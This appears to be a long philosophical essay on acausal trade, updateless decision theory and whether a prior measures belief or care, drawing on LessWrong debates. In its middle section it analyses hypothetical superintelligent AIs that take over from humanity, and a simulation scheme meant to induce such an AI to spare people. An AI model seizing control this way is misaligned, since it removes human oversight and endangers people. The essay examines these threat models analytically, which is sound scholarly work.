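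An updateless agent can also deny that the timing matters. The souls' negotiation illustrates the prior, and Dai's rule doesn't require anyone to make an agreement. Nate Soares takes this view in the discussion of Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He thinks it is a misconception that theories of this kind are about commitments made in ignorance. His example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert and gets a lift only if the driver predicts that he will pay on reaching town. Soares would pay at the cash machine because, when he imagines not paying, he imagines having died in the desert. He adds that the worlds he imagines don't come with labels marking one of them as real.

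This works well for the hitchhiker, whose rescue is real and who would be dead if he were the sort of person to refuse. But Agent 1 loses nothing real by refusing, so in that case the reply depends entirely on the missing labels. Soares describes civilisations that look across a multiverse and use their resources to rescue its less fortunate branches, and those branches exist.

A more practical answer is that someone else may have existed early enough to arrange the deal. Suppose an engineer is about to build a machine and does not know whether it will end up wanting happy animals or paperclips. If the engineer values both about equally, it makes sense to build the machine to serve both, whichever it ends up wanting. The deal is then worth the same +4.5 by either goal, and once built, the machine has no wish to change. Armstrong's argument does not apply to the engineer, but few pairs of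 strangers in different possible worlds have a common creator who cares about them both.

### The friend who would have done the same

Such deals may be less exotic than the souls make them seem. *Counterfactual trade* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015, posted as owencb) suggests that people can be read as trading with agents in situations that never came about. Suppose A can help B, and A readily imagines a situation with their positions reversed, in which B′, someone very like B, could help A′, someone very like A. If B′ would just as readily imagine A and B's situation, then A helps B and B′ helps A′. This works as long as A cares about A′ and B′ cares about B.

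Cotton-Barratt notes that trading with the situation in which positions are reversed leads to something close to the golden rule. He thinks this might explain why people feel weaker obligations to those further from them, since it is easier to imagine changing places with a neighbour than with someone from a distant society, and to expect that person to imagine it too. He speculates that if people traded with enough of these counterfactual others, their interests might converge on a kind of average. This average would resemble the souls' single function, but it would favour those who take part in such trade and those with more power to affect the world.

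One commenter doubted that the reversed situation is always well defined, since a slave owner in the nineteenth-century United States could hardly have changed places with a slave without both becoming utterly different people. Cotton-Barratt agreed that such counterfactuals are underspecified. But he argued that the trade requires no exact symmetry, only a situation in which the person who now has less power would have power over the other. He added that when the situation is harder to imagine, people will need a larger reward relative to what they give up.

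He gives two reasons for trading this way. An agent may care about the people in the counterfactuals, which he finds plausible given some beliefs about a large multiverse. Alternatively, the practice may be a workable rule of thumb that comes closer to what the agent ideally wants than other similarly simple rules.

The commenter Lumifer objected that "counterfactual" means the person doesn't exist, and asked how anyone can trade with a figment of their own imagination. Another commenter gave the example of helping a friend because the friend would have done the same, even though the friend will never repay the help. Lumifer replied that the friend is real, and that helping without hope of repayment is altruism, not trade. A third commenter distinguished the real friend, who receives the help, from an imaginary friend, who returns it. On this view, the helper benefits because the real friend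 is probably similar enough to the imaginary one to help when the need arises.

Cotton-Barratt answered that on his first ground the trading partners are people elsewhere in a large multiverse, and imagining them is a way of reasoning about them. On his second, treating the figment as a partner is a convenient way to trade with other real people who do the same. With both answers he concedes Lumifer's point, since any real return comes from somebody who exists. Another commenter remarked that the multiverse version is simply acausal trade with a real entity. When A helps B, a real person is better off even if the imagined exchange is an illusion. In the deal between the two species, by contrast, the species that survives the accident would be spending resources on goals that perhaps nobody in reality has.

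### Insuring against a lost world

In 2024, a long exchange below Matolcsi's post framed the question in terms of insurance. Humanity may one day build a superintelligent AI that shares its goals, or it may lose control to one that does not. Matolcsi proposes that people who reach the good outcome spend a little of their wealth rewarding AIs that take over but leave humans alive. They would run simulations of civilisations on the verge of building such an AI, realistic enough that a young AI couldn't tell whether it was in one. An AI that took over a simulated world and spared its people would receive ten planets in the real universe. An AI that spared humanity in the real world would give up one planet. If the AI cares only about how many planets it can use, and assigns probability s to being simulated, it should spare them if 10s > 1 − s, which means s > 1/11.

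An AI that reasons like this may itself be the simulation, so it falls under the exception that Armstrong left open. It need not value anything in a world that it knows isn't actual. Matolcsi regards the scheme as equivalent to acausal trade between worlds where humanity succeeds and worlds where it fails.

Soares replied that there might be very few successful worlds to trade on behalf of the unsuccessful ones. If humanity were 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success, only one branch in 2<sup>75</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, would succeed, and the survivors would struggle to secure even one star for the others by trading everything they had. Matolcsi disagreed that the count should start so late, when the outcome might already be nearly fixed.

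Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, proposed a wider pool, in which civilisations that did not yet know how competent they would be could agree that the survivors would put at least a thousandth of their resources into rescuing the rest. Soares compared this to selling health insurance to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour, because a competent civilisation could discover its own competence by thinking a little longer. Greenblatt answered that at the age of ten the smoker would have wanted to join, and that thinking longer here is like learning how the coin landed in the counterfactual mugging.

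Soares also worried that the civilisations in the pool would tend to fail together. Greenblatt thought that, even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1% of comparable civilisations would keep control of their universes, and that this would be enough. The disagreement affects whether the insurers exist. If some civilisations succeed while others fail, there are actual survivors who can rescue the rest. If all succeed or all fail, there is nobody to help when help is needed, and the pool is in the same position as the two species that could never coexist.

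James Faville argued that trade might still be possible with parties who do not exist, provided they had some prior chance of existing. For example, an AI that had taken over could trade with the human-aligned AI that would have existed if things had gone well. Faville took Soares's view to give that AI about a 15% chance of existing, and he thought the AI that took over should weight its offers by roughly that probability instead of by 2<sup>−75</sup>. Such a partner would have to offer more to make up for the risk that it would never exist, as Omega does with its $10,000. But a wider choice of partners also makes it easier to find attractive offers.

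Whether both sides gain from such a deal depends on how their utility grows with their resources. Suppose that exactly one of two agents exists, with a prior probability of 1/2 each, and that it controls 100 units of resources. Each agent can promise to spend some of its units on the other's goals. The table shows an agent's expected utility under the prior for three ways of valuing r units.

| Deal | Utility √r (rises more slowly than resources) | Utility r (rises in proportion) | Utility r² (rises faster) |
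|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Give 10, get 10 | 6.3 | 50 | 4,100 |
| Give 20, get 5 | 5.6 | 42.5 | 3,212.5 |
| Give 5, get 20 | 7.1 | 57.5 | 4,712.5 |

An agent in the first column values its first few units far more than its last, so it will give up 20 units in a world where it is rich to get 5 in a world where it would otherwise have nothing. An agent in the second column would gladly take the other side of that trade. An agent in the third column refuses every deal in the table and would want more than 31 units in return for 5, because it would rather have everything in one world than something in each.

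The participants disagreed about which column describes humanity. Matolcsi said that a total utilitarian should reject the scheme because the survivors give up several planets to save one. He supports it because he does not want his friends and their children to die. Soares guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, which puts him in the third column. Dai thought people's utility is roughly logarithmic in money today because they run out of good ways to spend it. He did not expect this to hold for future utilitarians spending resources on their ultimate goals. For them, giving up even a hundred-millionth of the universe would be a larger sacrifice.

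Faville also argued from the shape of the curve that a buyer of insurance has reason to prefer partners that exist, because it wants to be safe however things turn out. For an agent certain to have 100 units, giving up 50 for an even chance of 125 raises its average holding to 112.5. Under logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 93.5 units, so the agent should decline it. An agent whose utility does not level off should accept, and is therefore well suited to sell insurance to buyers who may not exist.

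But these are all expected gains, calculated before either side knows who exists. A seller that learns the buyer doesn't exist has given up its 5 units for nothing, whichever column it belongs to. Humans alive now can still agree to a deal because they don't yet know which outcome is theirs. An AI can do the same only if it already exists while the contest is undecided, or if it was updateless from the start. Any other AI that first considers the deal after taking over is in the same position as Armstrong's late customer. Faville was unsure how many AIs would be updateless.

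Humans also have to keep their side of the bargain after learning that they have won. Matolcsi wanted to commit now because he expected to care less about the bargain once he and his friends were safe. Dai asked why such a commitment would hold, comparing it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult would ignore.

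## Is the partner a physical being or the computation it runs?

Armstrong's late customer cannot buy insurance because an agent has to exist before it can agree to anything. This argument assumes that an agent comes into existence at a particular time and place. Vladimir Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, has instead argued on LessWrong that the parties to an acausal trade are abstract computations, and that the people, machines or civilisations running them only carry out what the computations decide.

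Nesov was answering a puzzle about determinism. In the many-worlds interpretation, physical law fixes how much weight each branch of reality has, and no branch can influence another. The questioner concluded that an agent that wants paperclips in every branch has nothing to choose, because the total is the same whatever it does. Nesov replied that an agent making a decision compares different descriptions of the whole multiverse, not branches within one, and that which description is true depends on what the agent's computation outputs. Another participant noted that, by the same reasoning, nobody would have a reason to pick up a cup, since the branches where they do and the branches where they don't would exist anyway.

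In Nesov's example, the agents A1 and A2 are computations. World W1 contains I1, a physical instance of A1, and world W2 contains I2, a physical instance of A2. A1 and A2 reason about each other and settle on a deal, which I1 and I2 then carry out. If A1 wants happy animals and A2 wants beautiful paperclips, I1 makes paperclips in W1 and I2 looks after animals in W2. I1 is only the means by which A1 controls W1, not a party to the trade. He thinks the arrangement becomes more practical if it starts from the instances. I1 and I2 put whatever common knowledge they have about each other into a third, much simpler computation, and both act on its output.

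### What has to exist

If computations exist at all, they exist in the way numbers do. The sum of 23 and 17 is 40 whether or not anyone works it out, and what A2 would decide about A1 likewise doesn't depend on whether any machine ever runs A2. In this sense every well-defined agent exists, including those that never physically existed, so requiring partners to exist rules none of them out.

But A1 wants happy animals, and a program that nobody runs can't make animals happy. If W2 is not real, it is still true that A2 would decide to help, but no I2 exists to act on the decision, so A1 gets no happy animals in return for I1's paperclips. The proposal therefore moves the existence requirement from the partner to the instance that must help the animals. Nesov doesn't accept even this weaker requirement, because he lets a computation take account of counterfactual places where it might be running.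 This updateless treatment of W2 needs the same defence as before.

The proposal weakens Armstrong's point about timing, because a computation does not begin to exist at a particular time, and what A1 would decide was already a fact before the accident that determined which species would exist. Armstrong can still reply that nothing in the only real world advances A1's goal in return.

If reality contains everything, W2 is real, but so are worlds with near-copies of A2 that respond to A1 in every other possible way. One sceptic on LessWrong concluded that any such deal is an illusion. A defender would have to say that the deal concerns how common the helpful responses are, not just whether a helpful A2 exists somewhere.

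### A partner inside one's own world

To reason about A2, I1 needs some representation of it in W1, and one might ask whether that representation could itself be the partner.

I1 might run A2 in full on a computer. If running the program is all it takes to be an instance, I1 has made its partner exist. This partner can think and bargain, and perhaps enjoy a reward, so I1 can help it. But anything the partner gives in return comes out of I1's own resources, because the partner has no W2 to act in.

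I1 might instead predict A2 by a shortcut, for example by proving that any program with certain features helps those who help it. W1 then contains a proof about A2, but nothing in W1 carries out A2's deliberation. An engineer's proof that a bridge would stand does not create the bridge, and it is hard to see why a proof about A2 would create A2.

Most realistically, I1 would know A2 only as a type, such as "civilisations that value paperclips", and have an estimate of how common that type is. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats cooperation with distant agents as a bargaining problem of this sort, in which each party is uncertain about the others' values and circumstances. A statistical description does not create any particular agent. If no member of the type exists anywhere, the trader has helped nobody and will receive nothing in return.

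### Might I be the simulation?

The partner also has to predict I1, and if it does so by simulation, I1 must consider, like the player in the counterfactual mugging, whether it is the simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this argument about Newcomb's problem in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005). He defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By that definition, a predictor that never fails must contain a copy of the player. The player cannot tell whether they are the copy, because the copy would do anything the player did to check. If the player is the copy, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put the million dollars in it.

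Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a causal decision theorist who thinks there is an even chance of being the copy. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 more if the player is the copy and $1,000 less if not, so its average advantage is $499,500. Taking one box is better on average whenever the probability of being the copy is above 1 in 1,001.

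The same reasoning gives agent 1 an ordinary causal reason to help a trading partner that runs simulations. Suppose helping loses one unit if agent 1 is real and brings about ten units if it is the simulation. Agent 1 should then help if its chance of being the simulation is above 1/11. The same applies to Matolcsi's AI.

This only works if the simulated player cares about the world outside the simulation, as *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges. A player who wants only their own future pleasure gains nothing from a million dollars paid to somebody else, especially if the simulation ends once they have chosen.

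The argument also seems to require a partner that exists, since only a real partner can run a simulation. But the possibility of simulation makes it harder to know that a partner doesn't exist. Suppose that, of the two species, only species 2 survived the early accident, and it now simulates species 1 to find out whether it would have helped. The simulated species 1 would study its geological record and conclude that species 2 had died out. A real species 1 would find the same record. Species 1 therefore can't use the record to rule out being in species 2's simulation, and if it thinks the chance of that is above 1/11, it should help. Someone who cares only about actual outcomes can accept this, because the reason to help is that the partner may exist.

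### Prediction without a copy

None of this applies if the partner predicts without simulating. Commenters objected to Aaronson that the predictor only has to foresee which boxes the player will take, and that a small part of the brain might be enough for that. Aaronson answered that the player could let the choice depend on anything, such as whether the names in some childhood memory have an odd number of letters between them, so anyone who could predict the choice could predict everything else about the player.

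This is a good answer for a player who is trying to be unpredictable, but most players aren't. As one commenter noted, if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the player knew and accepted it. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that works from the player's genes. Such a predictor doesn't need to run a copy of anyone, so a player who knows how it works can be confident of being real and no longer has the causal reason for taking one box.

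Cooper and colleagues nevertheless explore whether an agent should identify with a prediction that isn't a simulation, on the grounds that only an entity's functional properties matter. In one case the predictor is right 75% of the time, so taking one box is worth $750,000 on average and taking both $251,000. The agent can model this predictor as if it tossed a coin, filled the box at random on heads, and simulated the agent on tails. The agent should then assign a probability of 1/4 or 1/3 to being the simulation, depending on how it counts copies, and either is more than enough for a causal reasoner to take one box.

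They prove that something similar is possible whenever the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. The agent can then assign probabilities to "being" each of the various predictions so that causal decision theory permits the policy that looked best in advance. If the other party's behaviour can jump, no method of assigning the probabilities that meets two modest conditions works in every case. The conditions are that the method gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

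The theorem shows that causal reasoning can be made to agree with advance planning, but not that a gene test contains a person. Some writers on LessWrong accept that a gene test does contain one, or come close to accepting it, and treat anything that predicts an agent well as an instance of that agent, because this gives a simpler theory of both choice and identity. On that view, I1 would bring A2 into existence just by predicting it accurately. The existence requirement would then be very easy to meet, but the new partner would still have nothing of its own to offer in trade.

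Armstrong used to argue that it shouldn't matter whether someone had simulated an agent or predicted it in some other way, and he criticised causal decision theory and some forms of updateless theory for treating the two differently. In the *Acausal trade* post on pre-existence deals, he says he now thinks that argument is wrong. The rest of the post suggests a reason: a simulated agent can benefit from agreeing to a deal, while other kinds of prediction create no one who could benefit. The distinction doesn't matter to an updateless agent, because its policy influences the predictor's behaviour either way. For other agents, whether to accept a deal may depend on how the partner makes its predictions, which a trader in another universe is unlikely to know.

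### A contract instead of a partner

In 2026, a participant in a LessWrong discussion suggested that the counterparty could be a small computation that many agents follow, called a contract, rather than a particular agent. Large agents cannot simulate one another in detail, but they can all follow the same contract. Before seeing the contract's output, each agent commits to letting it influence some narrow part of the agent's behaviour. The contract then computes what its followers should do in each situation they might be in. Laws, social norms and moral principles coordinate people who have never met in much the same way. In the earlier *Acausal normalcy*, Critch also advises against fixating on one counterparty. He recommends writing down an argument about what agents in general would find agreeable, which he thinks moral philosophers have been doing, very roughly, for a long time.

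A sceptic tested the idea on a case in which cosmic expansion has split the universe into regions that can no longer affect each other. In one of them, an Omega will give $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, but only $1,000 if you don't. The proposer would burn the money. The contract here is the fact that Omega exists and that you know about it, and both sides act on this fact. The proposer conceded that talk of contracts adds little in so simple a case and is more useful when the contract has to reason about many situations.

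The sceptic then asked how anyone could know that some "giant messy agent" would follow the contract instead of laughing at those who wasted resources on it. In ordinary dealings, each side can inspect what the other has signed. The proposer replied that the contract itself must provide a way to judge who follows it, without relying on facts about any one follower's situation. That judgment might require only the fact that there are many followers, not who they are.

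This is a better account of how strangers could coordinate than one in which each simulates the other, because it requires much less of them. But it still requires somebody to exist. If a fraction f of the agents able to help you are followers of the contract, and their help would be worth 10 if all of them were, then giving up 1 to follow it yourself is worthwhile only if 10f exceeds 1. The estimate of f under the contract may include followers in merely possible worlds, but an agent that wants benefits in the actual world will count only real ones.

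### Sampling and free riders

Even a very capable civilisation could not simulate everyone it might trade with, but it could simulate a sample and use the results to decide how generous to be. In another online discussion, a participant objected that this invites free riding, since a civilisation that nobody has specifically simulated benefits from others' generosity without contributing.

Suppose a thousand civilisations each decide whether to give up 1 unit, and each receives 10 units times the fraction that do. A civilisation that stops giving saves 1 unit and lowers that fraction by a thousandth, so it loses only 0.01 units. If they all reason this way, the trade collapses. It survives if their decisions are sufficiently correlated. If a civilisation's refusal is evidence that at least another tenth of them will refuse too, that civilisation should expect to lose more than it saves. Evidential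 cooperation relies on this sort of evidence.

A respondent thought the problem was less serious. If every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated by a million others on average, however many civilisations there are. Each could reward only the civilisations it has simulated, and only if it saw them being generous to the ones they had simulated, so a free rider would lose its rewards. The respondent wasn't sure that civilisations could reach this arrangement. The arrangement also brings back the need for detailed simulation, which sampling was supposed to reduce, and only civilisations that really exist and run the simulations can give the rewards.

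### Unusual agents

Armstrong draws a further conclusion in another post in *Acausal trade*. A causally disconnected partner knows nothing about you in particular. It may have estimated how often life evolves and run some simulations, but you cannot tell it that you exist. An agent with rare values therefore gets little from trade, because few distant agents will have set anything aside for those values. Such an agent is also under less pressure to give, because its choices hardly affect what distant agents expect.

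His example is a human community whose members all want the same thing and who appoint one of themselves to decide how everything is used. By coincidence, they appoint you, and you make decisions in a way unconnected to how everyone else does. Distant agents base their view of humanity on what humans are usually like, so you can ignore every acausal trade without changing how they treat humanity. If your goals also differ from those of other humans, you have even more reason to ignore these trades, because the benefits of cooperating would do little for your goals. The community can't plan to exploit this loophole, because your appointment would then not be a coincidence, and distant agents could predict it.

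A rare agent may still find partners among its own kind. Suppose nobody knows whether agents of some type are extremely rare or fairly common. A member of the type can take its own existence as evidence that they are common. Agents of other types have no such evidence, so Armstrong expects the member to trade mostly with others of its type. He thinks the possibility of being in a simulation might change this, but he doubts that anyone would learn much by simulating unusual agents. He concludes that if all existing agents are unusual enough and their goals differ enough, there may be no acausal trade, even in a universe with many agents.

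## Can a prior measure how much one cares about a world, real or not?

Dai's updateless rule leaves open what the prior weights mean. If they are probabilities, it is hard to see why a world should keep its weight once everyone knows it isn't actual. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) lists four possible meanings he had considered or held, with his objections to each.

| What a world's weight measures | Which worlds are real | Dai's main objection |
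|---|---|---|
| Belief that this is the real world | Only one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and most possible worlds are lifeless, so we were very lucky |
| Belief that one is in this world | All of them | Before any observation there is no reason to favour one world, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| How real the world is | All, to different degrees | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
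| How much one cares about the world | All of them | It seems arbitrary which worlds one cares about, though arbitrary values may be allowed |

The weights can't all be equal because there may be infinitely many worlds. If there is one for each whole number, equal weights add up to infinity, or to zero if each weight is zero, rather than to one. A commenter suggested that physics allows only finitely many arrangements of matter. Dai replied that an agent must assign the weights before observing anything, and that even now nobody can be sure the universe is finite. If only one world is real, or some are more real than others, we also have nothing to base the weights on, because we know nothing about the process that makes a world real.

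Dai's general complaint is that a prior should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. For instance, weighting worlds by the length of the programs that produce them requires choosing a programming language. Evolution may have built useful information into our genes, but then evolution's own starting point needs explaining. Dai leaned towards reading a prior as a measure of how much one cares about each world, because that reading tolerates arbitrariness best. He admitted that it might only turn the difficulty into another hard problem about values, which may never be solved.

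### Likelihood and care lead to the same choices

In the deal between the two species, helping lowers an agent's utility by 1 and being helped raises it by 10. Suppose agent 1 gives its own world three times as much weight as the other world. The table shows three ways to split these weights between likelihood and care.

| Source of the weights | Own world (likelihood × care) | Other world (likelihood × care) | Value of the deal |
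|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 3/4 × 1 | 1/4 × 1 | 10 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = 1.75 |
| Care alone | 1 × 3/4 | 1 × 1/4 | 1.75 |
| Some of each | 1/2 × 3/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1.75 |

The calculation uses only the product of likelihood, care and utility, so the three agents rank every policy the same way. Nobody could tell from their choices which of them thought its own world more likely and which cared about it more.

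The two readings of the prior differ once agent 1 learns that it exists. The likelihood of the other world then drops to zero, but agent 1's care for that world need not change, because learning where one is doesn't show that what happens elsewhere matters less. The caring reading therefore explains why a prior would stay fixed, as it does in updateless decision theory, and Dai counted this in its favour.

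A commenter asked about an altruist who sees a coin land tails but still cares about the worlds where it landed heads. The altruist would still be practically certain that the coin landed tails in their own world. Another commenter observed that for someone who cares only about worlds they are in, reading a prior as a measure of care is much the same as reading it as belief about one's location. Such a person would refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. The caring reading therefore makes sense of updateless choice but does not require it.

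### Preferences without existence

Dai's caring reading still assumes that every possible world is real. In a 2014 dialogue on LessWrong, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant argued that an agent doesn't need this assumption.

His example is a dialogue about the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Speaker A pretends that a simple starting pattern eventually gives rise to creatures with language and technology. One of the creatures has worked out how to destroy their universe, and others are trying to stop it. Speaker B hopes they survive. B still hopes so when A says that the result will stay secret, and even when A says that the researchers have cancelled the simulation, because the hope concerns what the mathematical rules lead to, whether or not anyone runs them. B's concern weakens only when A says that the rules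 are really very complicated and take millions of bits to describe. B finds a rich world more beautiful and more important when it comes from simple beginnings.

A finally admits that nobody ran any simulation. A concedes some interest in what the rules would produce, but says it is negligible compared with A's interest in things that really exist. B answers that this "doesn't mean much to me", because B doesn't think that kind of existence is a real thing.

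Garrabrant accepts the everyday use of "exists." When people say that Paris exists and Minas Tirith doesn't, he takes them to mean that Paris is somewhere in the visible universe, which is true and useful to know. He rejects a further, absolute sense in which some worlds exist and others don't.

This differs from holding that all possible worlds are real. Someone who helps a distant partner because every world is real would lose that reason if the claim were false. B says that even if only this universe existed, it would still be better for the laws of mathematics to produce happy creatures from simple beginnings. Garrabrant said he believed in a multiverse of all mathematical structures, but B's preferences don't depend on it.

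The dialogue shows that someone can have consistent preferences without using a concept of existence, but not that everyone's preferences are like that. One commenter said that if he learned that existence was meaningless, and that all possibilities were on a par, he would change what he cared about. His values therefore refer to existence. Garrabrant would have to persuade him that those values rest on a confusion, and B's confidence doesn't do that.

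### What this does to a trade

If weights measure care, agent 1 does not need to know whether its partner exists. It can decide how much weight to give the partner's world and then apply the prior-based rule. Learning how big the universe is, or whether the many-worlds interpretation is true, would not by itself change the answer. What the partner would do still matters, but that follows from the description of the partner and its world, so agent 1 can try to work it out whether or not that world is real.

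By the same reasoning, Armstrong's agent makes no mistake in refusing the deal, since it gives zero weight to worlds where it never exists. The argument over insurance against never existing then becomes a disagreement about what to care about. Whether there is good reason to give all non-actual worlds zero weight is also a question about value.

Treating weights as measures of care also makes some agreements harder to reach. If two agents disagree about how likely a world is, evidence may bring them closer. But if each weights its own world at 0.95 and the other's at 0.05 because that is how much it cares about them, both refuse the deal, and no observation has to change their minds. They could still argue about what their preferences should be, though Dai thinks such arguments are much weaker than arguments about rationality.

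### Why not care only about pleasant worlds?

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why anyone free to choose the weights would keep the prior that science uses. Worlds that obey simple laws allow terrible things to happen to people, so it would be more pleasant to favour worlds where everything turns out as one likes. There are presumably infinitely many of those.

Dai replied that people don't do this because they care about what happens in the other worlds. He asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If he wouldn't, he already cares more about simple worlds. Dai traced real wishful thinking to a flaw in the brain, which rewards people for expecting good things even when they have reasoned badly.

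Suppose a $2 ticket pays $1 million in one draw out of ten million. With ordinary weights, the ticket returns 10 cents on average, a net loss of $1.90. Someone with wishful weights, who gave the winning worlds a hundredth of the total weight, would put its net value at $9,998 ($10,000 − $2) and buy as many as possible. They would end up poor in almost every simple world but would not mind, because they would have stopped caring about those worlds.

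A reader similarly asked Garrabrant why he didn't walk into a casino and care very hard about winning. A commenter explained that wanting to win is different from giving more weight to the worlds where one wins. Giving those worlds more weight would mean that everything else one values, such as one's family's welfare, stopped mattering in any world where one lost. Garrabrant agreed, and said he could perhaps reprogram himself to have such weights, but his present self would have no reason to, since it cares about what happens in the simple worlds.

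These replies explain why people who already care about simple worlds would not want to stop, but they give no argument to someone who started with wishful weights. Dai accepted this and said that choosing the initial weights, like choosing a utility function, is a job for moral philosophy.

### Simple worlds and the people in others

Another commenter asked Garrabrant where his concern for simple worlds could have come from, and whether monkeys, fish or bacteria were the first of our ancestors to have it. Garrabrant replied that evolution had produced minds that think in terms of simplicity in worlds where that works, and that even bacteria rely on chemistry staying the same. The commenter objected that bacteria are adapted to their actual environment, not to a mixture of all possible ones, and that once evolution has fitted a mind to its surroundings, there is no advantage in starting again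 from weights over all possible environments.

Garrabrant answered that his preferences about worlds he is not in don't affect what he does, so they carry no evolutionary disadvantage. This works for someone who only hopes that the creatures in the automaton survive, but not for a trader. A species that helps a partner in another possible world uses resources that its competitors in its own world keep for themselves. If concern for other possible worlds affects behaviour enough to support trade, natural selection should tend to remove it. People might still arrive at it by reflection, as they have with other values that don't help them reproduce.

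The moral objection is that simplicity seems irrelevant to how much a person matters. One commenter said that people in complicated worlds might be less beautiful in an abstract way, but that he should still help them if he could. Dai offered a way to reconcile the weights with equal concern for everyone. Each infinite string of 0s and 1s is treated as instructions for a computer. Half of one's care goes to the strings that begin with 0 and half to those that begin with 1, and each half is split again at the second digit, and so on. A world that needs a 10-digit program gets about 1/1,000 of the total, because that fraction of strings begins with the program. One that needs 30 digits gets about one billionth. The simpler world gets about a million times as much weight, and one can say this is because it has more copies.

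Garrabrant accepted this justification but wouldn't speak of "more copies", because he recognises no count of worlds apart from the weights he assigns. The million-to-one ratio therefore expresses only how much he cares. How the strings are divided also depends on which computer reads them, so treating strings equally need not mean treating people equally.

Suppose a trader cares about worlds in proportion to their weight in a simplicity prior. If a partner's world takes 20 more binary digits to describe than the trader's own, the partner's help must be worth more than 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times what the trader gives up. A trader whose concern doesn't depend on simplicity could accept far smaller returns.

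### Anticipation and error

People expect the future as well as plan for it. In Garrabrant's dialogue, A objects that someone whose weights are only preferences has no reason to anticipate an orderly world. B replies that actions matter more to B in the cases where B sees simple things, so B prepares for simple things, and asks how that differs from anticipation. Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) gives a similar account, in which anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, a bet that is won if the event happens, and being surprised means having lost such a bet.

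This accounts for what anticipation does, but it doesn't explain the regularities we observe, which most people want explained. One of Dai's readers pointed out that about half of his past coin tosses had come up heads, and asked whether the caring reading makes such regularities meaningless. Similarly, A asks B whether it isn't an extraordinary coincidence that we find ourselves in a simple world, if no world is more real than another. B replies that the question makes no sense, because calling something unlikely presupposes a measure of how much of reality is simple. B's answer is consistent, but anyone who accepts it can no longer treat the orderliness of their surroundings as evidence about reality.

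If a prior measures caring, it is also unclear how anyone's prior could be wrong. One reader asked Dai whether a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste. Dai said no, because the right beliefs and decisions still follow in a lawful way from one's preferences. Garrabrant later illustrated this with a coin that comes up heads 90% of the time. Someone who doesn't know the coin is biased gives heads 50%. If that figure comes from a more basic trust in simple explanations, it is a mistake, because the same trust, properly applied to how Garrabrant chose the coin, would have given a different answer. In his view, the only thing that can't be mistaken is the starting weights that express this basic trust, and those are also where two traders with different priors would disagree.

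### When the other worlds are real

Philosophers of physics had already proposed weights of care to make sense of probability in the many-worlds interpretation. If every outcome of a measurement happens, as that interpretation holds, it is unclear what a probability of 30% could mean. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that someone about to make a measurement needn't be uncertain about anything, because they know what will happen, including that they will have several successors. They have the same reasons to care about all of these successors as an ordinary person has to care about their one future self. The "probabilities" in decision theory then measure how much the person cares about each branch.

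Greaves holds that a rational person should care about each branch in proportion to the weight quantum theory assigns it under the Born rule, rather than choosing weights by taste. The physicist David Deutsch had tried to derive this from principles of rational choice. Greaves thinks his derivation depends on an assumption that is hard to justify once one gives up uncertainty, and that people should accept the rule as more or less basic. She also needs the rule to explain how experiments can support the theory, since a theory on which every possible result occurs somewhere would otherwise be compatible with any result.

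Greaves's proposal offers little support for trade with partners who don't exist, because all her branches are real, the people in them are the chooser's own successors, and the weights come from physics. Dai's caring reading also takes all the worlds to be real but lacks the other two features, and Garrabrant's view lacks all three.

The philosopher Huw Price has objected that branching gives people something new to care about, namely how good and bad outcomes are spread over the branches. Suppose a person will have two successors, on branches of equal weight, and can either give both 10 units of utility or give one 25 and the other nothing. Weighted care favours the unequal option, by 12.5 to 10. Someone with a single uncertain future might accept that gamble. But a person who knows that both successors will exist might not want either to go without, just as a parent might not want either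 of two children to go without.

Price's point limits the equivalence between likelihood and care. Suppose someone rejects the unequal option whichever successor gets the 25. Rejecting it in one case requires giving the first branch a weight below 0.4, and in the other a weight above 0.6. No weights describe this person, because they don't simply add up value across branches. The prior-based rule for trade assumes simple addition. Dropping that assumption needn't count against trade, though, since a deal between the two species puts happy animals in a world that would otherwise have none.

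### Deciding without probabilities

Matolcsi goes further than Dai and argues that probability is the wrong concept for questions of this kind. For everyday matters, he treats a probability as the odds at which one would be equally willing to bet either way. If he trusts a forecast of a 37% chance of rain, he will bet on rain at 30% odds but not at 40%. But choosing what to bet is difficult. Money doesn't work for a bet on hyperinflation, because the winnings would be worth little if it happened.

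He then tries bets on pleasant experiences, using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. At each waking she chooses between two bets. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the other gives her a piece if a new random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her probability for heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two bets.

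If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, the random number gives her an average of 3p/2 chocolates, against 1/2 from betting on heads. These are equal when p is 1/3. If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is worth no more than eating it once, only the chance of getting at least one matters. That chance is (3p − p²)/2, which equals 1/2 when p is about 0.382. Her probability therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences.

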